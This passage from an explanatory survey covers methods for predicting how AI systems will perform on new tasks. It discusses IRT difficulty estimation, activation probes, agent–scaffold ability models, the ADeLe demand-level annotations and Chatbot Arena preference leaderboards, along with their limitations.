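Plain IRT can't predict results on a question that no earlier system has answered, because it estimates the question's difficulty from those answers. For the same reason, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, tinyBenchmarks can predict results on single instances only if earlier models have attempted them. This is enough to fill in a system's missing results on a benchmark, but a user's next request is usually one that no earlier system has attempted.

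Truong and colleagues get around this by predicting difficulty from the question's text. They call the method amortised calibration, because the work of training the difficulty model is spread over all later questions. They place a short description of the benchmark in front of each question and use Llama-3-8B to compute an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A linear model, with weights fitted to the answers in the training data, then turns the embedding into a difficulty. For a new question, the builder computes the embedding, predicts the difficulty and puts it into the Rasch formula with the system's known ability.

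The predicted difficulties explained the answers about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each question, on both training and test data. Replacing Llama's embeddings with those of another model, Mistral 7B, led to the same conclusion. But the linear models learned from questions in the same 22 benchmarks, so this is evidence about new questions from those benchmarks and doesn't settle whether the method works on a new benchmark.

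The same idea can be used to estimate the ability of an untested model. Truong and colleagues applied a scaling law to 67 models, predicting ability as a linear function of the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The AUC was 0.82 for models and questions outside the training data. But developers of proprietary models often keep the amount of computing power secret, and two models that used the same amount would get the same predicted ability even if one were much better trained.

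### Similarity to reference models

A right-or-wrong mark discards most of what an answer contains. Two models may both fail a question, one with a small slip and the other with nonsense. Helm and colleagues use the full text of the answers to find out which earlier models a new one resembles. (Hayden Helm's surname has nothing to do with the HELM harness, although the study uses HELM Lite data.)

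One method predicts a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to a few of the questions. It computes an embedding of each answer, compares these with stored answers from earlier models, the reference models, and measures the distance between every pair of models. Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then places the models in an eight-dimensional space so that models with similar answers lie close together. A linear regression on the reference models' positions and known scores predicts the new model's score. Nobody has to mark the new answers, which helps when marking requires an expert or an expensive simulation.

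The study covered up to 95 models. The reference set for each prediction excluded the new model's entire family, so a Llama model's score was not predicted from the results of other Llama models. The table gives the average error in the predicted score, where 0.05 means five percentage points.

| Method | LegalBench, 1 question | LegalBench, 16 | LegalBench, 64 | MATH, 1 question | MATH, 16 | MATH, 64 |
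|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the reference models | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| New model's score on the questions asked | 0.462 | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.353 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
| IRT | 0.399 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.311 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Similarity to reference models | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.082 | 0.070 |

With a single question, similarity beats IRT by a wide margin. On LegalBench, though, it barely improves on guessing the average of the reference models, which requires no questions. Most models get similar scores there, so any method that stays near the average looks good. On MATH, where scores vary much more, similarity helps with very few questions but falls behind IRT by 16. In the longer MATH tests, a weighted average of the similarity prediction and the model's own score, with more weight on the score as the number of questions grows, was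 better than similarity alone.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, with enough reference models, the nearest one predicts a new model's score better than testing the new model on a subset of questions. The proof assumes that models with similar answers have similar scores, and that some reference model is close to any new one. The second assumption is doubtful for a frontier model that outperforms all its predecessors. A nearest-neighbour prediction can never exceed the best score among the reference models.

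The method predicts benchmark scores, not single outcomes. To predict single outcomes, a builder could describe a model by its eight coordinates, instead of its list of successes, in a generic predictor, though Helm and colleagues did not test this.

### Reading a model's activations

Someone with access to a language model's internals can look for signs that it will fail before it generates any text. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one of these lists and returns a probability, such as the probability that the model's answer will be correct.

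Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on mathematics and programming problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe reached an average AUC of 0.84 on three mathematics benchmarks. A classifier that used the words of the problem reached 0.64, and one that used only its length reached 0.61.

The results were worse for a model that reasons at length before it answers. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three reasoning settings:

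| Reasoning setting | Correct answers | AUC of linear probe | AUC of small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

These AUC values are uncertain because each is an average over three benchmarks, one of which, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At the high setting the model solved 93.3% of them, so the AUC for that benchmark depends on just two failures. But the decline also appeared in a separate test of how well the probe ranked 2,975 competition problems by the model's success rate. The rank correlation (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation) fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. A plausible reason is that much of what decides the outcome happens during the reasoning, after the probe takes its measurement.

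The same competition problems also had difficulty estimates based on human students' results. Probes predicted human difficulty much better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. However, difficulty for the model predicted its failures better than difficulty for humans did. A predictor that relies on how hard people find a task will therefore miss some cases where a model differs from people.

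Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to one of five models or settings. Their router picks the option with the highest predicted chance of success after subtracting a penalty for cost. On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the best single option at about 70% lower cost.

A new system still has to be tested, because each model needs its own probe, trained on that model's results. In this study, that meant collecting 5 or 50 answers to every training problem. The builder also needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on programming. A company that runs an open model on a steady stream of similar tasks can add a probe to a predictor that reads the prompt at little extra expense.

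### Agents

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a way to act on its surroundings. Results for the bare model may not carry over to the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers often infer an agent's behaviour from a model's answers to questions without good evidence that this works. An agent's inputs are far longer and more complex than a questionnaire's. The paper calls its own evidence against the inference preliminary.

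The scaffold can also greatly affect performance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of a set of software issues with one scaffold and 53.6% with another. A record that names only the model would not distinguish these two results.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, extend the Rasch model by giving the language model and the scaffold separate abilities:

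P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty)))

If the model contributes 0.8, the scaffold contributes 0.4 and the task has difficulty 0.7, the total is 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of success. Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's lets researchers combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, since the same models and scaffolds often appear on several of them in different pairings. It also lets them predict how a new pairing will perform, provided that both parts appear in the training data. A new model or scaffold still needs some tests of its own. Such predictions could save money, because one run of an agent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average.

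Adding the abilities assumes that a good scaffold helps every model and every task by the same amount on the formula's scale. Ge and colleagues checked this additive form and found that it held up, but the survey's figures are a reason for some caution. If the abilities add, a scaffold that lifts a model from 33.6% to 53.6% should lift one at 73.2% to about 86%. The survey's results with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The two ranges come from different sets of scaffolds, so the comparison is rough.

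Different scaffolds may also suit different tasks. *ReCreate* (2026) counted 184 software issues that one model solved with at least one of several scaffolds. With the best single scaffold, the model failed on 37 of them. Some of this gap may be luck. An agent with a 50% chance of solving an issue has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two attempts with the same scaffold.

Ge and colleagues predict the difficulty of new tasks from embeddings and another language model's ratings of each task. On all four of their coding benchmarks, this beat a baseline that predicted each agent's average success rate. The inputs include the correct solution and the tests that check it, which are available to a benchmark designer but not to a programmer with an unsolved bug. A predictor for everyday use would have to use only the problem description and the existing code.

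In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) went beyond coding, using results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They also show how misleading AUC can be here. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the Rasch formula reached an AUC of 0.715 because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this method can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. Using the difficulties that IRT estimated from the agents' actual results gave an AUC of 0.937.

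They therefore measured how well a predictor ranks tasks by difficulty after removing the differences between benchmarks. With all features combined, the rank correlation was 0.399 when the training data included tasks from the same benchmarks, and 0.225 on a benchmark absent from the training data. Embeddings alone gave 0.107 and 0.017. The best single group of features, which gave 0.193 and 0.137, measured a small language model's uncertainty about each word of another model's attempt to reason through the task.

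A correlation of 0.225 is too weak a basis for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job, but it can help a team choose which of several hundred candidate tasks to test first. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting difficulty takes about 25 times fewer tokens than running each task ten times. Large prediction errors are also useful, because a task that was predicted to be easy but that every agent fails may have a faulty test or no possible solution.

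## Describing tasks so that results carry over

A predictor can apply what it learned from a benchmark to a user's request only if it describes both in the same terms. Suppose a benchmark question gives a child's weight and asks for the dose of a medicine, with four options. A nurse pastes a page of notes into a chatbot and asks how much to give. An incident report describes a chatbot that got a dose wrong. The three texts differ in length, wording and format, but each task requires some medical knowledge and some arithmetic. If a predictor has learned how a system's success rate falls as tasks require more of each, it can use the benchmark results to judge the nurse's request.

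Builders can describe a task in four main ways. The levels and ratings in the table are invented.

| Description | Example for the nurse's request | Advantage | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface features | 640 words, contains digits | Free and exact | Length may mean many steps in one benchmark and a helpful passage in another |
| Text embedding | Close to other medical notes | Automatic for any text | Captures the topic better than the difficulty |
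| Human difficulty rating | "Hard for a student nurse" | Easy to understand | Slow, and people and models find different things hard |
| Demand levels | Medical knowledge 3, arithmetic 2 | One scale for all tasks | Depends on the judgement of the model that assigns them |

A few well-chosen features can predict an AI agent's results almost as well as a full set. In the Animal-AI navigation contest, Burnell and colleagues (2022) got a Brier score of 0.154 with three features. Using all the features improved it only to 0.148, while relying on each agent's own average gave 0.176. But features like these rarely transfer to other kinds of task. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues list inputs for ten kinds of prediction, and the lists have little in common. They include route and weather for a car journey, the team line-up for a video game, and the outline and audience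 for a marketing speech.

Demand levels are scores for how much of each ability or kind of knowledge a task requires. They are an attempt to describe tasks by features that transfer.

### Eighteen demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues define 18 demands and score each from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high).

| Group | Demands |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
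| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; applied sciences, including medicine and law; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Extraneous demands (2) | Atypicality; volume |

The extraneous demands make a question harder or easier without changing the ability it tests. Atypicality is how unlikely the question, or one like it, is to already appear on the internet or in textbooks. If the score is low, a system may have memorised the answer. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. For example, getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, although each requires the same arithmetic.

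A nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. It is 75 for a multiple-choice question with four options and close to 100 for a good open question.

The levels are meant to be comparable across demands, so that a 3 in logic is about as demanding as a 3 in chemistry. They are based on how large a random group of people must be before it almost certainly includes someone who can answer the question. A question is at level 3 if 95% of groups of 1,000 people would include such a person, but fewer than 95% of groups of 100 would. This means that between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer it. With each further level, the share of people who can answer falls by a factor of about ten. For the knowledge demands, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

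The team used the yardstick as a guide for writing the rubrics, which are the instructions for assigning levels, and did not test thousands of people on each question. Each rubric defines one demand, describes its six levels and gives three example tasks for every level. The team revised the rubrics several times while trying them out with human and AI annotators.

### Using a language model as the annotator

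Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o assign the levels. In each prompt, they gave it one rubric and one question, and told it to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. The prompt did not include the correct answer, so the method also works on requests that nobody has solved. GPT-4o gave one question about a 58-year-old patient 5 for applied science, 4 for natural science, 3 for logic, 2 for quantitative reasoning, and 0 for spatial reasoning and for modelling other minds.

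The result was ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks with 289,944 annotations. Annotating it by hand would have been impractical. A human annotator took 30 to 60 minutes to score 50 questions on a single demand, so one person would have needed 2,900 to 5,800 hours for the whole collection.

To check the annotations, five of the study's authors scored a sample of 900 question-demand pairs, with three of them scoring each pair. Where their scores differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise they used the majority score. The team then compared this consensus with GPT-4o's scores using r_WG, an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually accept values above 0.7.

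GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 for applied science to 0.94 for natural science and verbal expression. The people had agreed with one another slightly less before their discussion, at 0.83 on average. (One passage of the preprint calls the 0.86 a Spearman correlation, a measure of whether two raters rank questions in the same order, but the methods section gives it as r_WG.)

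These figures are less impressive than they look. On a six-level scale, an r_WG of 0.86 corresponds to a typical gap of about one level between the two ratings, and one level is supposed to represent a tenfold difference in how many people could answer. The human raters had also helped to develop the method, so outsiders new to the rubrics might agree less. A builder who plans to rely on the levels should have a few outsiders score a sample.

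### From demands to an ability profile

Once the questions have demand levels, one system's results are enough to estimate its abilities. In this method, an ability is the demand level at which the system succeeds half the time. To estimate a system's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues fit a logistic curve to its success rates at each level of that demand. At level 3, they use only questions on which no other demand exceeds 3. Otherwise the system might fail a question with easy chemistry because the logic is hard, and the failure would lower its estimated knowledge of natural science.

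Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science by this method. Its average accuracy on the questions used for the estimate was 62%. If the tester repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, that average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level and the ability would stay the same. Adding new systems can change the estimates for old ones with IRT, but not with this method.

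The abilities still depend on the choice of questions in another way, because questions at a high level of one demand usually have high levels of others too. In the supplement to the published version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits these correlations from the collection.

To see how to compare a task with a profile, suppose a tenant writes: "My contract requires two months' notice in writing, ending on a rent day. Rent is £900, due on the 5th. I emailed my landlord on 20 March. When can I leave, and how much rent do I still owe?" The dates and the sum are easy, but the answer depends on whether an email legally counts as written notice. The next table compares plausible demand levels for this request with the abilities of an imaginary small model that reasons well but knows little law. The chance of success for each demand comes from the Rasch formula, with the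 demand level as the difficulty.

| Demand | Level | System's ability | Difference | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied knowledge (law) | 4 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 18% |
| Logical reasoning | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 92% |

The builder has to combine the four chances into one. Their average is 70%, which is too high if a system that gets the law wrong can't make up for it with good arithmetic. The geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) gives more weight to the lowest chance and comes to 59%. If the system needs every ability, the answer may be closer to 18%.

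The profile also suggests that the tenant could help by pasting the relevant rules into the request. If this cuts the knowledge demand to 1, the chance for that row rises to 82% and the geometric mean to 86%.

Zhou and colleagues tested a formula of this kind with all 18 demands and a term for guessing. It reached an average AUC of 0.757 with a compromise between the ordinary and the geometric mean. When they scored the questions on two older taxonomies instead, the same formula reached 0.700 with Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and 0.671 with a list of six common uses of language models, so the choice of demands matters. The formula needs some care with open questions, because the guessing term is zero when nobody could guess the answer, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero.

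### Predicting success from demands

A trained predictor does better than the formula. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 18 demands and unguessability. They compared these forests with two predictors that use the question's text. One was a random forest trained on the average of the question's word embeddings from GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers. The other was LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success directly.

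They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the predictions into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and takes the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, so 0 is perfect. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

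| Predictor | Familiar tasks: AUC | ECE | New tasks: AUC | ECE | New benchmarks: AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.810 | 0.022 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
| GloVe embeddings | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.740 | 0.047 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.788 | 0.075 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, demand levels are better calibrated than the fine-tuned model but rank successes and failures no better. Their advantage grows as the tasks become less familiar. When the researchers withheld whole benchmarks from training, the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, and the fine-tuned model's average calibration error was more than three times that of the demand levels.

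These results are the best evidence so far that describing tasks by their demands carries over, but the comparison with embeddings is a little unfair. Averaged GloVe vectors ignore word order, and a modern language model's embeddings might do better. The fine-tuned LLaMA is a stronger baseline, and its AUC on new benchmarks is 0.055 lower than that of the demand levels.

Some of the skill also comes from question format. Zhou and colleagues still got an AUC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks using only atypicality, volume and unguessability. Learning that multiple-choice questions are easier to get right doesn't help a predictor when every user asks open questions. But the other 16 demands alone reached 0.731 on new benchmarks, close to the full set's 0.747.

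Predictive performance on new benchmarks also varied between subject systems. The AUC fell only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions and to many benchmarks covering separate parts of the range of demands. If they are right, a builder should choose training questions that cover many combinations of demands instead of adding more of the same. This can also save money by reducing the number of questions needed. When the team removed some questions with near-identical demands, the remaining 6,179 gave almost the same ability profiles.

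A single random forest for all 15 models, with the model's identity as an extra input, reached an AUC of 0.735 on new benchmarks, about the same as separate forests for each model. Results from other systems therefore added little, but each model already had thousands of results of its own. The study doesn't test whether demand levels improve a predictor that has only 100 reference instances, which is what a builder with a new system would most like to know.

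The choice may depend on how much computation each method needs. Training the random forest takes about 4 seconds per subject system, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned LLaMA. But each new request needs 18 annotations, and GPT-4o could write up to 1,000 tokens for each, so annotating a request may produce far more text than the subject system's answer. The annotations are worth producing if the builder reuses them for many systems, or if a failure is expensive. Using only the six most important features reduced the AUC on familiar tasks from 0.839 to 0.811 and barely changed it on new benchmarks, where it was 0.742. The most important feature was how much a task requires knowing the limits of one's knowledge, followed by unguessability. But the ranking differed between model families, so the same six may not work for a new family.

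*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. The published version covers the same AI systems as the preprint, and the newest of these systems date from the turn of 2025.

### Where the annotations may fail

In the study, GPT-4o annotated the questions, helped to filter them, marked answers together with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was one of the 15 subject systems. This overlap could hide some failures. If GPT-4o overlooks the trap in a question, it will rate the question as easy and then answer it wrongly, so the predictor will be confident that GPT-4o answers correctly.

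GPT-4o was the most predictable subject system, but this doesn't show whether the annotator and the subject system share blind spots, because GPT-4o was also the most predictable on familiar tasks for the two predictors that used no annotations. Part of the reason may be that Zhou and colleagues removed about 12% of the remaining questions, where the two marking models didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. This would have cleaned up GPT-4o's labels more than the other systems' labels. An average AUC also can't reveal a rare shared blind spot. A more direct test is to have a model from another family annotate the same questions and check whether confident predictions fail more often where the two annotators disagree. People can then read the questions that both annotators rated as easy but the subject system got wrong.

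The filtering also made the prediction task neater than real use. The team left out tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, then dropped 27% of its 21,996 questions, including those that GPT-4o had rated as clearly ambiguous or subjective. Users often make such requests. A system may fail on a vague request that has low demands on every scale because it misunderstands what the user meant. Similarly, two slightly different phrasings of a question can get the same demand levels but different answers.

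The scale also has a ceiling. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses ADeLe to follow models over time and finds almost linear progress. It notes that no question has a level above 5, which weakens the estimates for the most capable models. If a model succeeds on most level-5 questions, its ability is above 5, but the estimate of how far above depends entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric for questions at level 5 and beyond. Anyone predicting the systems of late 2026 needs that extension more urgently than a better classifier.

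#### Agents

The rubrics apply to a text that contains the whole task, but an agent finds out what its task involves as it works. A request to "fix the login bug" might get low scores for comprehension and knowledge, yet the agent may have to search 200 files, run tests and recover from its own mistakes. Volume partly accounts for this because it measures the time a person would need, but no demand covers using tools or keeping track of a changing environment. An annotator could also score the files and the tools' descriptions, but this wouldn't show which of them the agent will need.

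Demand levels can work for agents if somebody writes suitable scales. *Beyond the high score* applies the idea to a contest in Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games that test cooperation. The researchers annotated the cooperative demands of each scenario and inferred the agents' abilities with a Bayesian model that links demands and abilities to scores. Top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation, and the contest's organisers reported that the winner had used hard-coded rules for particular environments. A predictor given only the contest scores would have overestimated how well such an entry cooperates. The researchers thought their annotations should be more complete, overlap less and contain fewer empty entries. They also suggest treating the game environment as a separate influence on performance, because its physical constraints can stop an agent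 from showing an ability it has.

#### Incident reports

Incident reports are the hardest to annotate because they often leave out the task. "A chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice" could describe an answer to a trick question about chemistry or to a simple one about cleaning products. The prompt for GPT-4o requires a number from 0 to 5, with no "unknown" option, so the annotator would invent a level for such a report, and the predictor would treat it like any other level. A builder should add an "unknown" option, ask for a range when the report doesn't support a single number, and leave the level blank when it supports neither.

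Hindsight can also distort ratings of tasks taken from incident reports, which, unlike benchmark questions, reveal that the system failed. An annotator who knows this may rate the task as harder than it was, and the predictor would then learn a strong link between demand and failure that the ratings created. Giving annotators only the request and its circumstances, with every mention of the outcome removed, avoids this.

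Even a perfect annotation would explain only some incidents, because the 18 demands measure what a system needs to be able to do. They can help to predict a wrong dose, but not whether a capable system will help a user stalk someone, which depends on its tendency to refuse. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add scales for propensities and values. Until such scales exist, a builder needs separate features for harmful intent, the people at risk and the damage a mistake could do.

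## Using human feedback as outcome data

Users bring AI systems the vague, personal and open-ended requests that benchmarks leave out, and their feedback on the answers gives some idea of how well the systems handled them. Sometimes user approval is what the builder wants to predict. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that wants to know how people will rate the short music videos of a system it has yet to train. But users sometimes approve of wrong answers, and a builder who wants to predict correctness has to allow for that.

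### What each kind of feedback measures

| Feedback | Outcome it measures | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Correctness, or quality by a written standard | Most answers, because experts are slow and expensive |
| Pairwise preference | Which of two answers a person likes better | People who don't visit the comparison site |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval of one answer | Users who press neither button |
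| Edits, retries and follow-up messages | Whether the user wanted something more or different | Users who gave up, and users who never noticed a mistake |

Expert grading comes closest to measuring correctness, but there is rarely enough of it. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes a question-answering system whose answers people would find acceptable 73.3% of the time. If people grade only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%.

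Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are plentiful, but the users who give them may not be typical. For example, 800 of 1,000 users might be satisfied and 200 dissatisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users press thumbs up and 10% of the dissatisfied users press thumbs down, the log will contain 16 approvals and 20 complaints. The approval rate in the log will be 44%, although 80% of all users were satisfied.

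User behaviour is harder to interpret. A user who asks for a second version may have disliked the first or may just be curious. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 real conversations with chatbots. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback on the previous answer, but attempts to improve a model with such feedback had mixed results. The wording of a complaint can still be informative. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that when models were given the user's criticism, a larger share of their revisions improved the content and not just the style. A builder should therefore store the text of the follow-up message, not just record that there was one.

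### From preferences to a leaderboard

The best-known collection of preferences comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Counting each model's wins would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a score and assumes that

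P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent's score in place of a question's difficulty. Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

Leaderboards usually stretch the scores to the scale of the Elo system for rating chess players. On that scale, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains, a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. The formula becomes

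P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If one model is rated 100 points above another, people should prefer its answer 64% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) is about 0.64.

The 64% doesn't show whether either answer is correct. Both models might be right on 95% of requests, with the higher-scoring one writing more clearly, or both might be wrong on most of them. As in the Rasch model, only differences between scores matter, so there is no particular score above which answers are good.

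The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences follow a single ranking. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then people should prefer A to C 76% of the time. If they prefer C instead, no set of scores can fit all three results. Arena takes only the range of its scores from Elo. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) notes that the Elo method gives recent results more weight, while Arena weights all votes equally because it assumes that a model doesn't change. It also warns that people can manipulate any leaderboard that relies on the Bradley–Terry model, even one with impartial organisers.

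### Predicting preferences for a single prompt

One overall ranking hides large differences between tasks. Questions about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of the prompts on Chatbot Arena, so collecting the 3,000 to 5,000 votes needed for a stable SQL ranking would take months.

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, avoided this wait by training a language model to produce a separate ranking for every prompt. The method has four steps:

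1. Take a small language model that already follows instructions. The team tried six, with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters.
2. Remove the last layer, which normally chooses the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one Bradley–Terry score for each of 130 models.
3. Feed in the prompt from a past vote, take the scores of the two models that answered it, and turn the difference into a probability.
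4. Measure the log-loss between this probability and the actual vote, adjust the weights, and go through up to 1.5 million votes in this way.

The trained predictor reads only the prompt, so it can rank all 130 models before any of them answers. The last layer has no output for a new model, so adding the model requires votes on its answers.

Voters on Chatbot Arena can also choose "tie" or "both bad". The second option is especially useful to someone predicting failures, since it is the only vote that rejects both answers. To use it, Frick and colleagues added an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of 0. In this version,

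P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The chance of a "both bad" vote is 33% if both models score 0 on a prompt and 6% if both score 2. The scores now have a fixed reference point, although that point still depends on what voters consider bad.

On 41,507 votes held out of training, the best predictor had a much lower log-loss than the ordinary leaderboard. Its improvement over the leaderboard was several times as large as the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. Combining the predictions for 100 to 250 prompts gives nearly the same ranking for a whole category, such as mathematics, as using thousands of votes.

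The team also built routers that send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and entered them on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. The best router scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the best single model. A 25-point gap means people would prefer the router's answer about 54% of the time. This router used the predictor with 1.5 billion parameters. The team attributes its lead over routers with larger predictors to chance, so the 25 points may slightly overstate the gain from routing.

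Frick and colleagues also tested the method on LiveBench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions with objectively right answers. Their 7-billion-parameter router scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from, so preferences contain some information about which model is more likely to be right. That is enough for choosing between models, but a 64% chance of being preferred doesn't imply a 64% chance of being correct. In February 2026, Arena released a product based on this approach, a router called Max that draws on more than 5 million votes.

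### Which models get the votes

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited 243 models on Chatbot Arena, using several data sources with 2 million votes. They disclose that some of them work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They found that the site had shown models from OpenAI or Google in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the maximum for a smaller developer such as Allen AI. They estimate that these two companies together received about 40% of all the data. The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it. A retired model's score then depends on old votes, which reflect the prompts and opponents of that time.

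The most serious charge in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was that developers could test many variants privately without having to publish all their scores. Meta tested 27 unreleased variants before releasing Llama 4. If a developer tests many equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high, because it partly reflects luck.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the site shows the best models more often because users enjoy them more. It estimated that testing 50 variants gains a developer about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and expected this gain to vanish as new votes came in. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of being preferred from 50% to only 51.6%.

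LMArena also put the share of open models at 40.9%, and objected that the study had left out models such as Llama. This disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues attribute 29.7% of the data to models with downloadable weights and another 8.9% to fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%.

Simon Willison, a software blogger, complained that the first replies from LMArena's operators ignored the hidden scores. Even if the effect on the ranking is small, someone who trains a predictor on public votes never sees the variants that did badly. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrived after release. This helps readers of the leaderboard, but the missing results remain unpublished.

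A builder can partly correct for unequal attention to models by giving each vote less weight the more often its pair of models appears. One person may also have voted many times, which is harder to correct for because the Arena data used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* include the time, language and type of task but not the voter's identity. A builder therefore can't tell whether 1,000 votes came from 1,000 people or 50, and confidence intervals that treat every vote as independent may be too narrow.

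### Approval of wrong answers

People can only reject the mistakes they notice. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. They then asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They made few such errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check. Few people could check a geography answer such as the largest city within 98 km of Altea from memory.

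People's sense of difficulty was still informative, because the models were right less often on questions that people expected to be hard. But the models made some mistakes at every level of difficulty. The models that developers had trained to follow instructions also declined to answer less often, and many of their additional answers were wrong. If users give a thumbs down to an honest "I don't know" and a thumbs up to a plausible mistake, labels based on those ratings will rank the more harmful outcome higher.

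The newest models in the study date from 2023, and none used long reasoning or external tools. The same team later collected examples of similar failures in o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these can't establish how common the failures are. The leaderboard itself provides better evidence on recent systems. In July 2026, Arena's *Factuality in the Arena* reported an automatic check of more than 2 million factual claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Preference and factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the top models by preference lost points when the ranking gave more weight to accuracy.

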